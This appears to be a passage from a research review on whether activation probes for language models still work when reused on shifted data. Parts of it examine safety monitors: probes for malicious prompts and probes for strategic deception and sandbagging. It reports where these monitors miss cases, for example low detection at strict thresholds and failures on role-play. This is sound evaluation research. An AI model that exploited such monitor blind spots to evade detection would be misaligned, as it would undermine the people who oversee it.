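Ding and Zhang's results show how much the choice of layer can matter. They fitted logistic probes to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 160 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect from the CLadder benchmark. They then applied the frozen probes to two sets of 160 questions from CounterBench, a benchmark that uses nonsense words in place of real causes and effects.

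| Layer | Reuse on "adjacent" questions | Reuse on "transitive" questions | Source accuracy, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.506 | 0.988 |
| 8 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.975 |
| 12 | 0.594 | 0.575 | 0.981 |
| 16 | 0.506 | 0.606 | 0.994 |
| 20 | 0.769 | 0.894 | 0.981 |
| 24 | 0.844 | 0.913 | 0.981 |
| 28 | 0.725 | 0.850 | 0.950 |

Source accuracy is high at every layer from 4 onwards but barely predicts transfer. It peaks at layer 16, where reuse gives 0.506 and 0.606. At layer 24, reuse gives 0.844 and 0.913, 34 and 31 points higher. Probes refitted on CounterBench wouldn't have identified the best layer for reuse either, since they did best at layer 8.

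Ding and Zhang state that they picked layer 24 after seeing the transfer scores, and they also report results for layer 16. Their choice of layer used target labels, so the probe is partly adapted to the target data. Had they not disclosed this, readers would take 0.844 and 0.913 for the performance of a probe built entirely from source data.

Picking the best of several layers also inflates a score by chance, but that effect is much smaller. If eight layers all had a true accuracy of 0.85 and independent errors, the best of them on 160 examples would score about 0.89 on average. The improvement at layer 24 is far too large to be luck, so some layers do transfer better than others.

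A researcher can keep that improvement and still have a clean test by choosing the layer on one labelled target set and scoring the probe on another. The adjacent questions alone would have selected layer 24, so 0.913 on the transitive questions is a fair score for that procedure. The probe is still adapted, because choosing its layer required labelled CounterBench questions.

The leak from choosing a layer on the test data matters less when all the layers perform similarly. In their main experiment, Ding and Zhang fitted probes on questions whose evidence agrees with common sense and applied them to questions whose evidence contradicts it. According to the main text, they chose the layer by accuracy on the first group, but according to an appendix, they used accuracy on the second. The probes scored at least 0.919 at both layer 8 and layer 16 in every model tested at those layers, so the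 conclusion hardly depends on which criterion they used. In other cases, the choice of layer matters more. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions for statements and their negations are opposite in early layers and aligned in later ones, so reporting a single layer can hide the reversal.

Researchers can also choose layers and token positions without looking at target scores. Marks and Tegmark copied activations from one prompt into another and looked for the positions where this changed the model's answer. For encoder-decoder models, Burns and colleagues used whichever part generally gave the lower unsupervised loss. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used the final layer by default.

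### What each metric registers

Even when every setting comes from the source, the metric determines which failures are visible. David and colleagues used 29 public datasets to test probes that classify prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as malicious or benign, and scored them in several ways. For each dataset, they fitted a probe on the other 28 and tested it on that dataset. The last column of the table gives the results for a linear probe at the last token of the user's message.

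| Metric | Changes if all target scores shift equally? | Classes needed | Result on left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | No | Both | 0.814, mean of 7 datasets |
| Accuracy at a fixed threshold | Yes | Either or both | 77.5%, all 29 datasets, weighted by size |
| False-positive rate at a fixed threshold | Yes | Negatives | 0.1% to 99.6%, 13 benign datasets |
| Share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate, threshold reset for each dataset | No | Both | 38.9%, mean of 7 datasets |

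On held-out examples from familiar datasets, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and an accuracy above 99%, and it caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. On new datasets, the AUROC was 0.814, and at a 1% false-positive rate the probe would miss most malicious prompts. AUROC alone therefore understates the decline for a monitor, which has to operate at a low false-positive rate.

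AUROC also doesn't detect a shift that changes all scores by the same amount. In the earlier example, it stayed at 0.998 while a quarter of the answers were wrong. Pooling the datasets before computing AUROC reveals some of these shifts, because positives from one dataset are then ranked against negatives from another. For a small nonlinear probe, David and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.844 within datasets but 0.747 after pooling. They concluded that the scores were not comparable across datasets. The two figures also weight the datasets differently, so shifts may not explain the whole difference.

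Accuracy depends on the mix of benign and malicious prompts, and only seven of the 29 datasets contain both. On an all-benign dataset, accuracy is one minus the false-positive rate, and on an all-malicious one it is the share of attacks caught. The overall accuracy of 77.5% combines these two quantities. Because 32.4% of the prompts are malicious, a monitor that labeled every prompt benign would score 67.6%.

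The false-positive rates on the benign datasets are the most informative results for anyone planning to deploy such a probe. The linear probe flagged 0.1% of the Python exercises, 92.7% of the function-calling requests and 99.6% of the multi-turn conversations involving tools. AUROC is undefined for these datasets because they have no positives, so reporting only AUROC would leave out these failures.

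For regression, R² can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, fitted probes to Pi0, a model that controls a robot arm, to predict the positions of the gripper and the object it was handling. They compared R² for a probe fitted and tested on standard simulated scenes, the same probe reused on altered scenes (for example, with different lighting or camera angles), and a probe refitted on the altered scenes. The reused probe had the lowest R² in 96.6% of comparisons for the gripper and 92.9% for the object.

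Ruiz and colleagues plot any R² below −1 as −1. For the object's position, the median R² of the reused probes was about −1.32 with one set of features and −3.33 with another, so at least half of the values in each case were below the cut-off and look the same in the plot. The cut-off doesn't change which protocol did worst as long as the other scores are above it, but it can greatly change an average. For example, the mean of 0.8 and −9 is −4.1, but replacing −9 with −1 raises it to −0.1. Reporting the median and the number of values below the cut-off avoids this problem.

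R² can be very negative even when the errors are small in absolute terms, because it divides the squared error by the variance of the quantity in the test data. If a probe's typical error is 2 cm, its R² is 0.96 when the object's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm and −3 when the standard deviation is 1 cm. Reporting the error in centimetres as well would show whether a lower R² comes from a worse probe or a narrower range of positions. A constant error doesn't affect correlation, so predictions that are all 10 cm too far to the left can still correlate perfectly with the truth.

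Ruiz and colleagues concluded that the altered scenes' features were still informative but misaligned with the original ones. Refitting the probes recovered much of the lost performance in most cases, which supports the claim that the features were still informative. The evidence for misalignment is weaker because they used least squares without a penalty, which could have allowed small weight errors like those in the earlier regression example. A penalty chosen on source data might have removed some of the failure without any change to the features.

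### Fixed thresholds and recalibration

Even when a probe is fitted without a particular dataset or topic, its threshold may still be tuned on it. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes a 2023 test by Azaria and Mitchell, who used a small nonlinear network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, trying five layers of each model. The sixth topic didn't affect the network's weights, but whether the test counts as strict reuse also depends on how the threshold and the reported layer were chosen. A threshold of 0.5 on the network's output uses nothing from the sixth topic, whereas tuning the threshold to that topic is a partial refit.

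David and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5, the midpoint of the probe's output range, for every left-out dataset. This threshold needs no information from the new data, so the resulting accuracy shows how a probe would perform if its developer shipped it without calibration data for each domain. They argue that tuning the threshold to each dataset would instead test whether the probe and a calibrator transfer together, so the score would not isolate the probe's quality.

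The case for recalibrating is that a deployed monitor soon collects enough unlabelled inputs for its operator to set a threshold that flags 1% of them. If one input in a thousand is malicious, the false-positive rate is then between 0.9% and 1.0%, however many attacks the probe catches. Unlike centring on the mean, this works best when positives are rare. An operator could correct a constant offset in the probe's scores this way within days, so testing with a fixed threshold may make a probe look worse than it would be in use.

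Burns and colleagues tested this kind of threshold correction on language models' own answers, not on a probe. They moved the threshold until half of the answers fell on each side, and average accuracy rose from 62.8% to 67.2%. The correction used no labels from individual examples, but it relied on knowing that the two answers were equally common.

Recalibration has limits too. To use a separate threshold for each kind of input, the operator must know which kind each input is. With one threshold for all traffic, stopping the false alarms on tool-use conversations could mean missing attacks elsewhere. Recalibration also can't fix a poor ranking. The 38.9% in the table is an average across datasets, each with a new threshold set using its own labels. Even so, the probe caught 93.5% of malicious prompts in one dataset and 0.5% in another. The lower figure is imprecise because only about 50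 of that dataset's 5,000 prompts are benign, but the probe clearly still performed poorly there with a new threshold.

David and colleagues report these recalibrated results separately from those at the fixed threshold. Any partial refit should be reported this way, with strict reuse on one line and the adapted probe on another, along with the amount and kind of target data the adapted probe used. When both lines use the same metric and test examples, the difference between them is the part of the transfer gap that the adaptation removes.

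## Choosing shifted test data, and how far reused probes fall

Even when every part of a probe comes from the source data, the result of a reuse test depends on which source and target datasets the researcher picks. Published scores on new data range from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

### Designs for a reuse test

The simplest design has one source dataset, A, and one target dataset, B. The researcher fits a probe on A, applies it to B and obtains a single error, e(A→B). This takes little work, but with only one pair, the researcher cannot tell whether a poor result is typical of A, of B or only of the combination.

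A full source-by-target matrix can show this:

1. Divide each of k datasets into a fitting part and a test part.
2. Fit one probe on each dataset.
3. Test every probe on every test part, which gives k² errors, with one row per source and one column per target.

In each column, the diagonal entry is e(T→T) and the other entries are e(S→T), so subtracting the diagonal entry from any other gives a transfer gap. Entries along a row have different targets, so comparing them mixes the transfer gap with differences in target difficulty.

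In the leave-one-dataset-out design, which David and colleagues used for malicious prompts, each dataset is the test set for a probe fitted on all the others. This resembles the situation of a developer who has gathered all the available labelled data and then meets a new kind of data. The test is easy if one of the fitting datasets closely resembles the left-out one. Pooling also tends to increase the amount of fitting data, so a fair comparison with probes fitted on one dataset has to cap the total.

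A researcher with only one dataset can hold out whole topics, as Azaria and Mitchell did, or whole sentence templates. Many probing datasets consist of a few templates filled in with different names or numbers, so a random split does not test any shift.

Suppose a dataset contains 50 statements about cities, each in 20 wordings, and a random fifth of the 1,000 sentences forms the test set. For a typical test sentence, the fitting data contain about 15 of the 19 other wordings of the same statement and 39 of the 49 other sentences with the same wording. A probe could get a perfect score by learning which of the 50 statements are true. The score is a valid estimate of e(S→S), but it doesn't measure how well the probe works on new statements or new wordings. Holding out ten statements tests the probe on new statements, and holding out four wordings tests it on new wordings. Doing both at once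 leaves only 640 sentences for fitting and 40 for testing, with 320 that belong to neither set.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to predict how many tokens a language model had left to write in its response. In one dataset, the prompt asks the model to count from 0 up to a number n, and in another, from n down to 0. The fitting and test sets both contain one response for every n from 0 to 300, so the test prompts repeat the fitting prompts exactly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe fitted on counting down had an average error of 4 tokens on its own test set. On counting up, its error was 184 tokens, worse than the 118 from always guessing the median. When the model counts down, the number it has just written nearly gives the amount left, but when it counts up, the amount left shrinks as the numbers grow. A probe that relied on the current number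 would therefore fail when moved from counting down to counting up.

### Five settings of increasing shift

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues compared several of these designs on the same test data. Their framework, ProbeDrift, tests probes that estimate how correct a language model's answer is, and they trained over 2,000 of these probes. Three of the test datasets have short answers (about two words), and three have long answers (averaging 21 to 54 words).

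They scored the probes by the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To calculate it, the researcher discards the answers one by one, starting with those the probe considers least reliable, and tracks the average correctness of the answers that remain. The area under this curve is then compared with the areas for a random order and for the best possible order:

PRR = (AUC_probe − AUC_random)/(AUC_best − AUC_random)

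A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and a negative score is worse than chance. If a probe discards four answers in the order wrong, right, wrong, right, the average correctness of the remaining answers is 0.5 before any are discarded, then 0.67, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.67. The best order gives a mean of 0.79 and a random order 0.5, so the PRR is 0.57. The AUROC of the same ranking is 0.75, so PRR and AUROC scores cannot be compared directly.

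For each test dataset, Stacey and colleagues fitted probes on five selections of data, each with 1,800 examples in total. The table lists the selections for SciQ, a set of science questions. It also gives the average PRR of a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B across the three datasets of each length.

| Setting | Fitting data when SciQ is the target | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
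| In-distribution | 1,800 examples from SciQ | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Leave-one-out | 200 from each of nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 medical questions | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 600 from each of three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 1,800 dialogue summaries | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The in-distribution row uses the refit protocol, because its probes are fitted on data from the dataset under test. The drop from that row to any other is therefore a transfer gap, unaffected by differences in difficulty. Reused probes lost between about a quarter and three-fifths of their PRR on short answers and were close to chance on long answers.

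On short answers, a simpler method did better than the probe unless the probe was fitted on the target dataset. The method uses the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer, which requires no fitting and so is the same in every setting. This probability had a PRR of 0.57 on short answers but was useless on long ones, with a PRR of −0.01.

The settings are supposed to become harder from top to bottom, but the scores for short answers do not follow that order. A probe fitted on summaries from three datasets did better than one fitted on medical questions from a single dataset, even though answering medical questions is closer to the target task. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings differ in diversity, answer length and domain as well as distance from the target. Chance also affects the scores, since each comes from a single training run. When they repeated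 the several-datasets setting five times on a smaller group of test sets, the standard deviation was 0.05. The last three scores for short answers are therefore too close to rank with confidence, but the drop from 0.63 is much larger than this noise.

Leave-one-out testing alone would have been misleading about some methods. One hybrid method combines an answer's probability with the distance of its activations from the fitting data. On short answers from Llama, its leave-one-out PRR was 0.59. This was the only result in any shifted setting where an existing method beat the answer's probability alone. When the researchers fitted the same method on a single question-answering dataset, its PRR fell to −0.14.

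The near-total failure on long answers depends partly on how the researchers measured correctness. The main experiments used AlignScore, which automatically scores an answer's factual consistency with a reference. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with long answers, the middle-layer probe's PRR fell from 0.39 in-distribution to 0.04 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.19 after fitting on several datasets from a different task. When GPT-5 judged correctness for both fitting and testing, the scores were 0.69, 0.31 and 0.46. The losses were still large, but the probe remained well above chance.

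### Choices that matter only on new data

The middle-layer probe in these experiments is not linear. It is a small neural network with four layers, based on Azaria and Mitchell's design. Stacey and colleagues also tested linear versions, with results averaged over two language models and three datasets:

| Probe on the middle layer | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
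|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact least squares | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, exact least squares on principal components | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Linear, ridge regression | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

A linear probe fitted by gradient descent did about as well on a different task as the nonlinear probe, so the losses in the main experiments are not limited to nonlinear probes. The exact least-squares fit did much worse, but restricting it to the principal components, the directions of greatest variance, recovered much of the loss. This agrees with the analysis by Tang and colleagues, since the activations have more than 1,800 dimensions and the probe was fitted on only 1,800 examples. However, the experiment did not measure how the variance changed between datasets.

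The choice of response tokens barely affected in-distribution scores but mattered more when the probe was fitted on a different task. Across six language models, a probe on the average of all response tokens had an in-distribution PRR of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for a probe on the last response token. In the leave-one-out setting, both averaged 0.27. After fitting on a different task, the averaged probe had a PRR of 0.20 and the last-token probe 0.08. Using only the first two tests would have missed this difference.

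The choice of layer also mattered more for transfer than for in-distribution performance. Probes on the middle layer averaged 0.59 in-distribution and probes on the last layer 0.55, but when fitted on a different task they scored 0.20 and 0.05, respectively. The measure of correctness used as the training label also mattered more for transfer in some of the tests on short answers. Adding or removing layers in the probe's own network made little difference to transfer.

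A developer who tuned a probe on held-out source data would learn almost nothing about which settings matter for transfer, as in Ding and Zhang's experiments.

### What the successful deception probes were tested on

Some reused probes have done much better. In one of the best-known tests, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone in pursuit of a goal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that these probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

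The fitting data were far simpler than those scenarios:

1. The researcher takes a short factual statement, such as one about blue whales, and inserts it as the model's response to two different instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one.
2. The researcher collects the activations on the response but leaves out the last five tokens. This removes the words that would reveal whether the statement is true.
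3. A logistic regression learns to tell which instruction came before the response.

The shift is considerable, because the researchers trained the probe on short statements they had inserted and tested it on longer responses that the model had written in elaborate scenarios. But the AUROC on each dataset measures only whether deceptive responses score higher than honest ones in the same scenario, so it does not show whether ordinary text scores low. Natarajan and colleagues describe follow-up work in which Parrack and colleagues found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

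A probe with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate at a useful threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) examines probes for deception by AI agents, including a falsification probe with an AUROC of 0.979. This probe detected 56.8% of the positive cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to the small model Gemma 2 9B and tested the resulting probe on ten deception datasets. Its mean AUROC was 0.689. It scored highest (0.984) on a game in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, and lowest (0.374) on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. On sandbagging, one of the successes in the original study, it scored only 0.518, though the change of model may explain part of that difference. Probes refitted on each dataset reached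 at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the needed information in nearly every case.

An AUROC of 0.374 means that the probe tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In one example, the model was assigned the role of a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about software faults in an aircraft, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the probe scores truthful answers as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie.

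The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC across 2,000 probes fitted with different instruction pairs, factual statements, token selections and layers. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the token selection 0.6%. In a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

These percentages depend on the alternatives in the experiment. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 57 pairs of instructions, including some controls about harmless behaviour such as joking, but they compared only three layers, none of them early in the network. A wider range of layers could have raised the layer's share, and the ProbeDrift results suggest it would. The experiment shows that, among reasonable layers and simple factual statements, the contrast in the instructions largely determined which probe they obtained.

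Matching the instructions to the target helped somewhat. The instruction pair with the best average on a small validation set raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, and raised the score on the MASK questions from 0.374 to 0.697. The second method chooses the pair using the target's own test labels, so it is a partial refit and its scores are optimistic. When Natarajan and colleagues instead chose the pair on one half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, so some of the benefit would remain on data not used to choose the pair.

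### The shift in the high-stakes test

The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues also transferred well, with a mean AUROC above 0.91 on outside data, according to a workshop abstract of that work. The six test datasets included medical notes, mental-health conversations, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful output, so the text differed from the synthetic fitting data in subject, format and origin.

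The rule for labelling the text changed much less. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10 in both the fitting data and the test data. The researchers discarded examples rated 4 to 7 and those GPT-4o was not confident about. They checked a sample by hand and found that people mostly agreed with the labels. However, the filtering left out the borderline conversations that a deployed monitor would encounter, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

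McKenzie and colleagues also used some information from the targets to choose their probe. They compared several rules for combining tokens and selected the one with the highest mean AUROC on development examples from four of the six test datasets. The selected probe learns how much weight to give each token, so it is more flexible than a simple linear probe on averaged activations. The other two datasets, on mental health and on provoking harmful output, had no development examples, so they are the cleaner test. A probe on the last token alone did poorly throughout, which is consistent with the ProbeDrift results for distant shifts.

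The results of this study and ProbeDrift may differ partly because they probe for different concepts. Whether a conversation is high-stakes usually follows from its subject, which is explicit in the text, while the correctness of an answer depends on facts that may not appear in the text at all. This is a conjecture, since no experiment has varied the concept while holding the shift constant, but it is a reason not to expect monitors for different properties to transfer equally well.

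### The same probe on different targets

The results for a single concept can vary just as much. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether a linear probe could recognise questions that a model has enough information to answer. They fitted the probe to Gemma 2 on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. The probe was 85% to 90% accurate on held-out SQuAD questions.

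They then applied it to four other datasets. At a late layer, it performed well on equations, where an unanswerable problem asks for the product of n and t without giving a value for t. It did poorly on questions about celebrities' ages, where an answerable question names a famous actor and an unanswerable one names an unknown person. The equations, like SQuAD, require the model to check the given text, while the celebrity questions require it to recognise a name. At an earlier layer, performance on the equations was considerably worse too.

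Unstable fitting does not seem to explain this variation, because probes fitted on different random samples of SQuAD pointed in very similar directions. The choice of source dataset had a large effect. When Heindrich and colleagues fitted the probe on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it transferred considerably worse. BoolQ's unanswerable examples pair a passage with a question from a similar example, so they cover only one way a question can be unanswerable.

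Merzouk and colleagues measured the influence of the source dataset more systematically, using a source-by-target matrix for each of three language models. The matrix below shows the average errors, in tokens, for Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and OpenThoughts problems that call for long reasoning. The first row gives the baseline error from always guessing the target dataset's median.

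| Fitted on | Counting up | Counting down | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (median guess) | 118 | 118 | 70 | 172 | 188 |
| Counting up | 35 | 99 | 101 | 229 | 280 |
| Counting down | 184 | 4 | 88 | 236 | 279 |
| GSM8K | 131 | 150 | 39 | 164 | 200 |
| MMLU-Pro | 105 | 119 | 64 | 122 | 147 |
| OpenThoughts | 100 | 101 | 108 | 133 | 137 |

Across the three language models, probes fitted on natural-language datasets beat the target's floor in 29 of 44 cases. Probes fitted on the two synthetic counting datasets did so in only 2 of 28, both transfers from counting up to counting down. None of the 22 transfers from counting to natural language beat the floor, but 10 of the 18 from natural language to counting did.

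These 72 cases are not independent, because they come from only 15 combinations of language model and fitting dataset. Merzouk and colleagues therefore treat their significance tests as summaries and also report each model separately. The natural-language probes succeeded in 7 of 12 cases on Llama, 4 of 8 on Mistral and 18 of 24 on Olmo, so the asymmetry does not depend on a single model.

A reused probe only has to beat the floor to count as a success, so the counts hide large differences in quality. The probe fitted on OpenThoughts succeeded on both MMLU-Pro and counting up, but it achieved 77% of a refitted probe's improvement over the median guess on MMLU-Pro and only 21% on counting up.

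The two groups also had different amounts of fitting data, with 301 examples for each counting dataset, about 7,500 for GSM8K and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the OpenThoughts probe had only 800 examples and beat the floor on three of its four targets, while the GSM8K probe, with far more but more uniform examples, beat it on one of four. Variety in the fitting data is a better explanation, and it would also account for the poor transfer from BoolQ and for Checkervarty's results with synthetic conversations.

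### Rewording the same statements

Reused probes can fail even when the shift seems much smaller than a change of dataset. Natarajan and colleagues recount that Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes on negated versions of the statements they had been fitted on. The probes misclassified the negated statements, even though the subjects were the same.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied rewording with the refit protocol. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, rearranging the word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They fitted new probes on the altered statements and tested them on statements altered in the same way. In their study, "out-of-distribution" means outside the distribution of the language model's training data. They measured this by perplexity,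 the exponential of the average negative log probability the model assigns to each token, which is higher when the model assigns the tokens lower probabilities.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for simple statements in their original form. The score fell as perplexity rose, at similar rates for linear and nonlinear probes. It also fell in the other model families and on harder datasets, most steeply on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Performance declined even more steeply when the model was asked directly whether a statement was true, so the loss was not confined to probes.

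Haller and colleagues conclude that how models represent truth depends on familiar wording. Some alterations may also have made the statements harder to understand, which would lower the score even for a model with robust knowledge. In either case, the drop in score is a rise in e(T→T), and a probe reused from the original statements would have that error plus any transfer gap.

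## What to compare a transfer score with

A probe's score on new data is hard to interpret without knowing what other classifiers achieve on the same data. In the single-author preprint *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted the locations of places around the world from the spelling of their names alone, with an R² of 0.61. For places in New York City, the R² was only 0.33. A probe with an R² of 0.5 would therefore beat the spelling baseline in New York but not worldwide. A reused probe also needs an upper reference, because a modest score may be close to the best achievable from the target data.

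### The refitted probe as an upper reference

The practical upper reference is a probe refitted on the target. For a fair comparison, the two probes should differ only in the distribution that supplied their fitting data. This requires four things:

- Both probes face the same target test examples. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark tested each probe on a random fifth of its own dataset but on the whole of every other one, so scores for refitting and reuse on the same dataset come from different sets of examples.
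- Both fits use the same number of examples.
- The splits keep related examples together. Otherwise the refitted probe sees near-copies of its test examples, an advantage that the reused probe lacks.
- Both fits use the same method and the same rule for choosing the regularisation penalty, such as cross-validation within each fitting set. Copying the penalty's numerical value isn't enough, because its effect depends on the number of examples and the scale of the activations.

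Marks and Tegmark used logistic regression on the test dataset as the upper reference for every type of probe. The gap between their mass-mean probes' scores and this reference therefore reflects changes in both data and method.

The number of fitting examples can even reverse the result. Take the earlier Gaussian example, in which a perfect target probe has an error of 2.3%, and suppose that the activations have 1,000 dimensions with equal noise in each. A difference-of-means probe fitted on n examples per class estimates each class mean with an error of variance s²/n in every dimension. Over p dimensions, the squared length of the error in the difference is about 2ps²/n, and almost all of it is perpendicular to the true direction. The cosine between the fitted and true directions is therefore about

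d/√(d² + 2ps²/n)

The table applies this to a target direction 30 degrees from the source direction, with the threshold in the right place for both probes.

| Examples in each fit, both classes | Refitted probe | Reused probe, same number of source examples | Reused probe, unlimited source examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.3% | 17.7% | 4.2% |
| 300 | 7.0% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| 2,000 | 3.0% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
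| 10,000 | 2.4% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

With 100 target examples, the refitted probe makes more than three times as many errors as a reused probe with unlimited source data. It matches the reused probe only at about 750 examples. With fewer than that, the transfer gap is negative because the refit is noisy. The negative gap disappears when both probes are fitted on the same amount of data.

Comparing probes trained on different amounts of data can still help a developer choose which one to deploy. With 100,000 source examples and 100 target labels, the better choice here is the reused probe. To measure how much the distribution shift itself lowers the score, though, both probes need the same number of training examples, enough for the refitted probe's error to have levelled off.

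### Recovered accuracy

In 2024, a post on the forum LessWrong, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, built the refitted probe into the score. Its author, who writes as mishajw, fitted about 1,500 linear probes to Llama-2-13b-chat, one for each combination of eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. Every probe had 400 fitting questions, or fewer where the dataset was small, so the sizes roughly matched. The measure was

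recovered accuracy = accuracy of the reused probe / accuracy of the best refitted probe

with values above 100% cut to 100%. Among the probes at layer 13 or later, 36% recovered more than 80%. The best one, a difference-of-means probe fitted on a dataset about classifying topics, recovered 92.8% on average. Mishajw took this as evidence for a single general notion of truth in the model.

The ratio makes transfer look better than it is because it doesn't subtract chance. If the refitted probe is 95% accurate, a reused probe that recovers 80% of that is 76% accurate. On a balanced yes-or-no dataset, that is only 58% of the refitted probe's improvement over guessing, and random guessing would score 53% on the ratio. A commenter objected that a random probe might recover 100%. Mishajw replied that the reference was the best probe for each dataset, so a random one would do poorly against it. That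 answers the objection as stated, but a probe at chance still gets a different score on each dataset.

In another respect, the measure can understate transfer, because it divides the score of one method at one layer by the score of the best of 80 probes, chosen on validation data from the target. Part of any shortfall may reflect the choice of method. Linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference of means for the data's covariance, did better than plain difference of means on the dataset it was fitted on and worse on others. For most datasets, mishajw avoided thresholds by checking only whether the correct answer scored above the incorrect one, so the figures leave out failures that a shifted threshold would cause.

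### A text-only classifier that also has to transfer

A better zero point than chance is what the wording alone can predict. A researcher who wants to know whether a reused probe beats the wording has to put the text through the same transfer test:

1. Describe each source statement by its words, pairs of adjacent words and short strings of letters.
2. Fit a classifier to these features and the source labels, choosing its type and settings on held-out source data.
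3. Apply the classifier, unchanged, to the target examples on which the probe is tested.

Garg calls the result the transfer floor and calculates it for the truth probes of Marks and Tegmark. They found that probes fitted on statements comparing two numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. This held for the two larger LLaMA-2 models and for every fitting method they tried. The table gives the accuracies of their mass-mean probes beside Garg's floors.

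| Fitted on | Tested on | Text-only classifier | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City locations, plain and negated | Spanish words, negated | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| City locations | City locations, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first row is much stronger evidence than a high score on the number comparisons. Garg's text-only classifier, when fitted and tested within a single dataset, was 99% accurate on "larger than" and 97% on "smaller than", because a statement that begins with "ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. A probe could therefore score perfectly on those datasets by using only the number words. Those words don't help with Spanish vocabulary, where the text-only classifier falls to chance but the probe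 stays above it.

In the last row, the number words that make a "larger than" statement true make a "smaller than" statement false, so the text-only classifier gets every answer wrong. The probe on the 13B model does almost as badly. This agrees with a plot by Marks and Tegmark in which true and false statements separate along opposite directions for the two datasets in that model. In the 70B model, the statements separate along a common direction for both datasets, but the reused probe is only slightly better than chance.

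The floor of 0.35 for negated city locations has a different cause. The negated dataset repeats every city and country from the plain one, with "not" inserted and the label reversed. Garg's selected classifier had memorised pairs from the source, which pushed it below chance on the target, while a linear text classifier stayed near chance at 0.47. Source and target can therefore contain reworded versions of the same examples, so grouping has to cover both datasets.

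A floor below chance should not go into a normalised score. With a floor of zero, the 70B model's 0.55 would look like more than half of the possible improvement, although it is close to chance. Garg instead compares such scores directly with both the floor and chance.

Besides wording, plausibility could explain a high transfer score, because a language model's activations also carry information about how plausible a statement is as text. To test this, Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes were accurate on the Spanish vocabulary, where truth and the 70B model's log probability have a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. The score of 0.97 in the first row could therefore still reflect plausibility, even though it is far above the text-only floor. The second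 row is more convincing, because the correlation for negated Spanish statements is −0.89 and a probe that tracked plausibility would fail there. A thorough comparison includes the model's own probability as a second floor, much like the unsupervised baseline in ProbeDrift.

A text-only classifier can also transfer well, which sets a high floor for the probe. Garg examined conversations in which GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-Chat played users of a given age, gender or socioeconomic status. A text-only classifier fitted on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested on the Llama-2-Chat ones was 88% accurate for age, 76% for gender and 90% for status. A reused probe that scored 88% on age would therefore have been no evidence that it detected anything beyond the wording, however different the two sources seemed.

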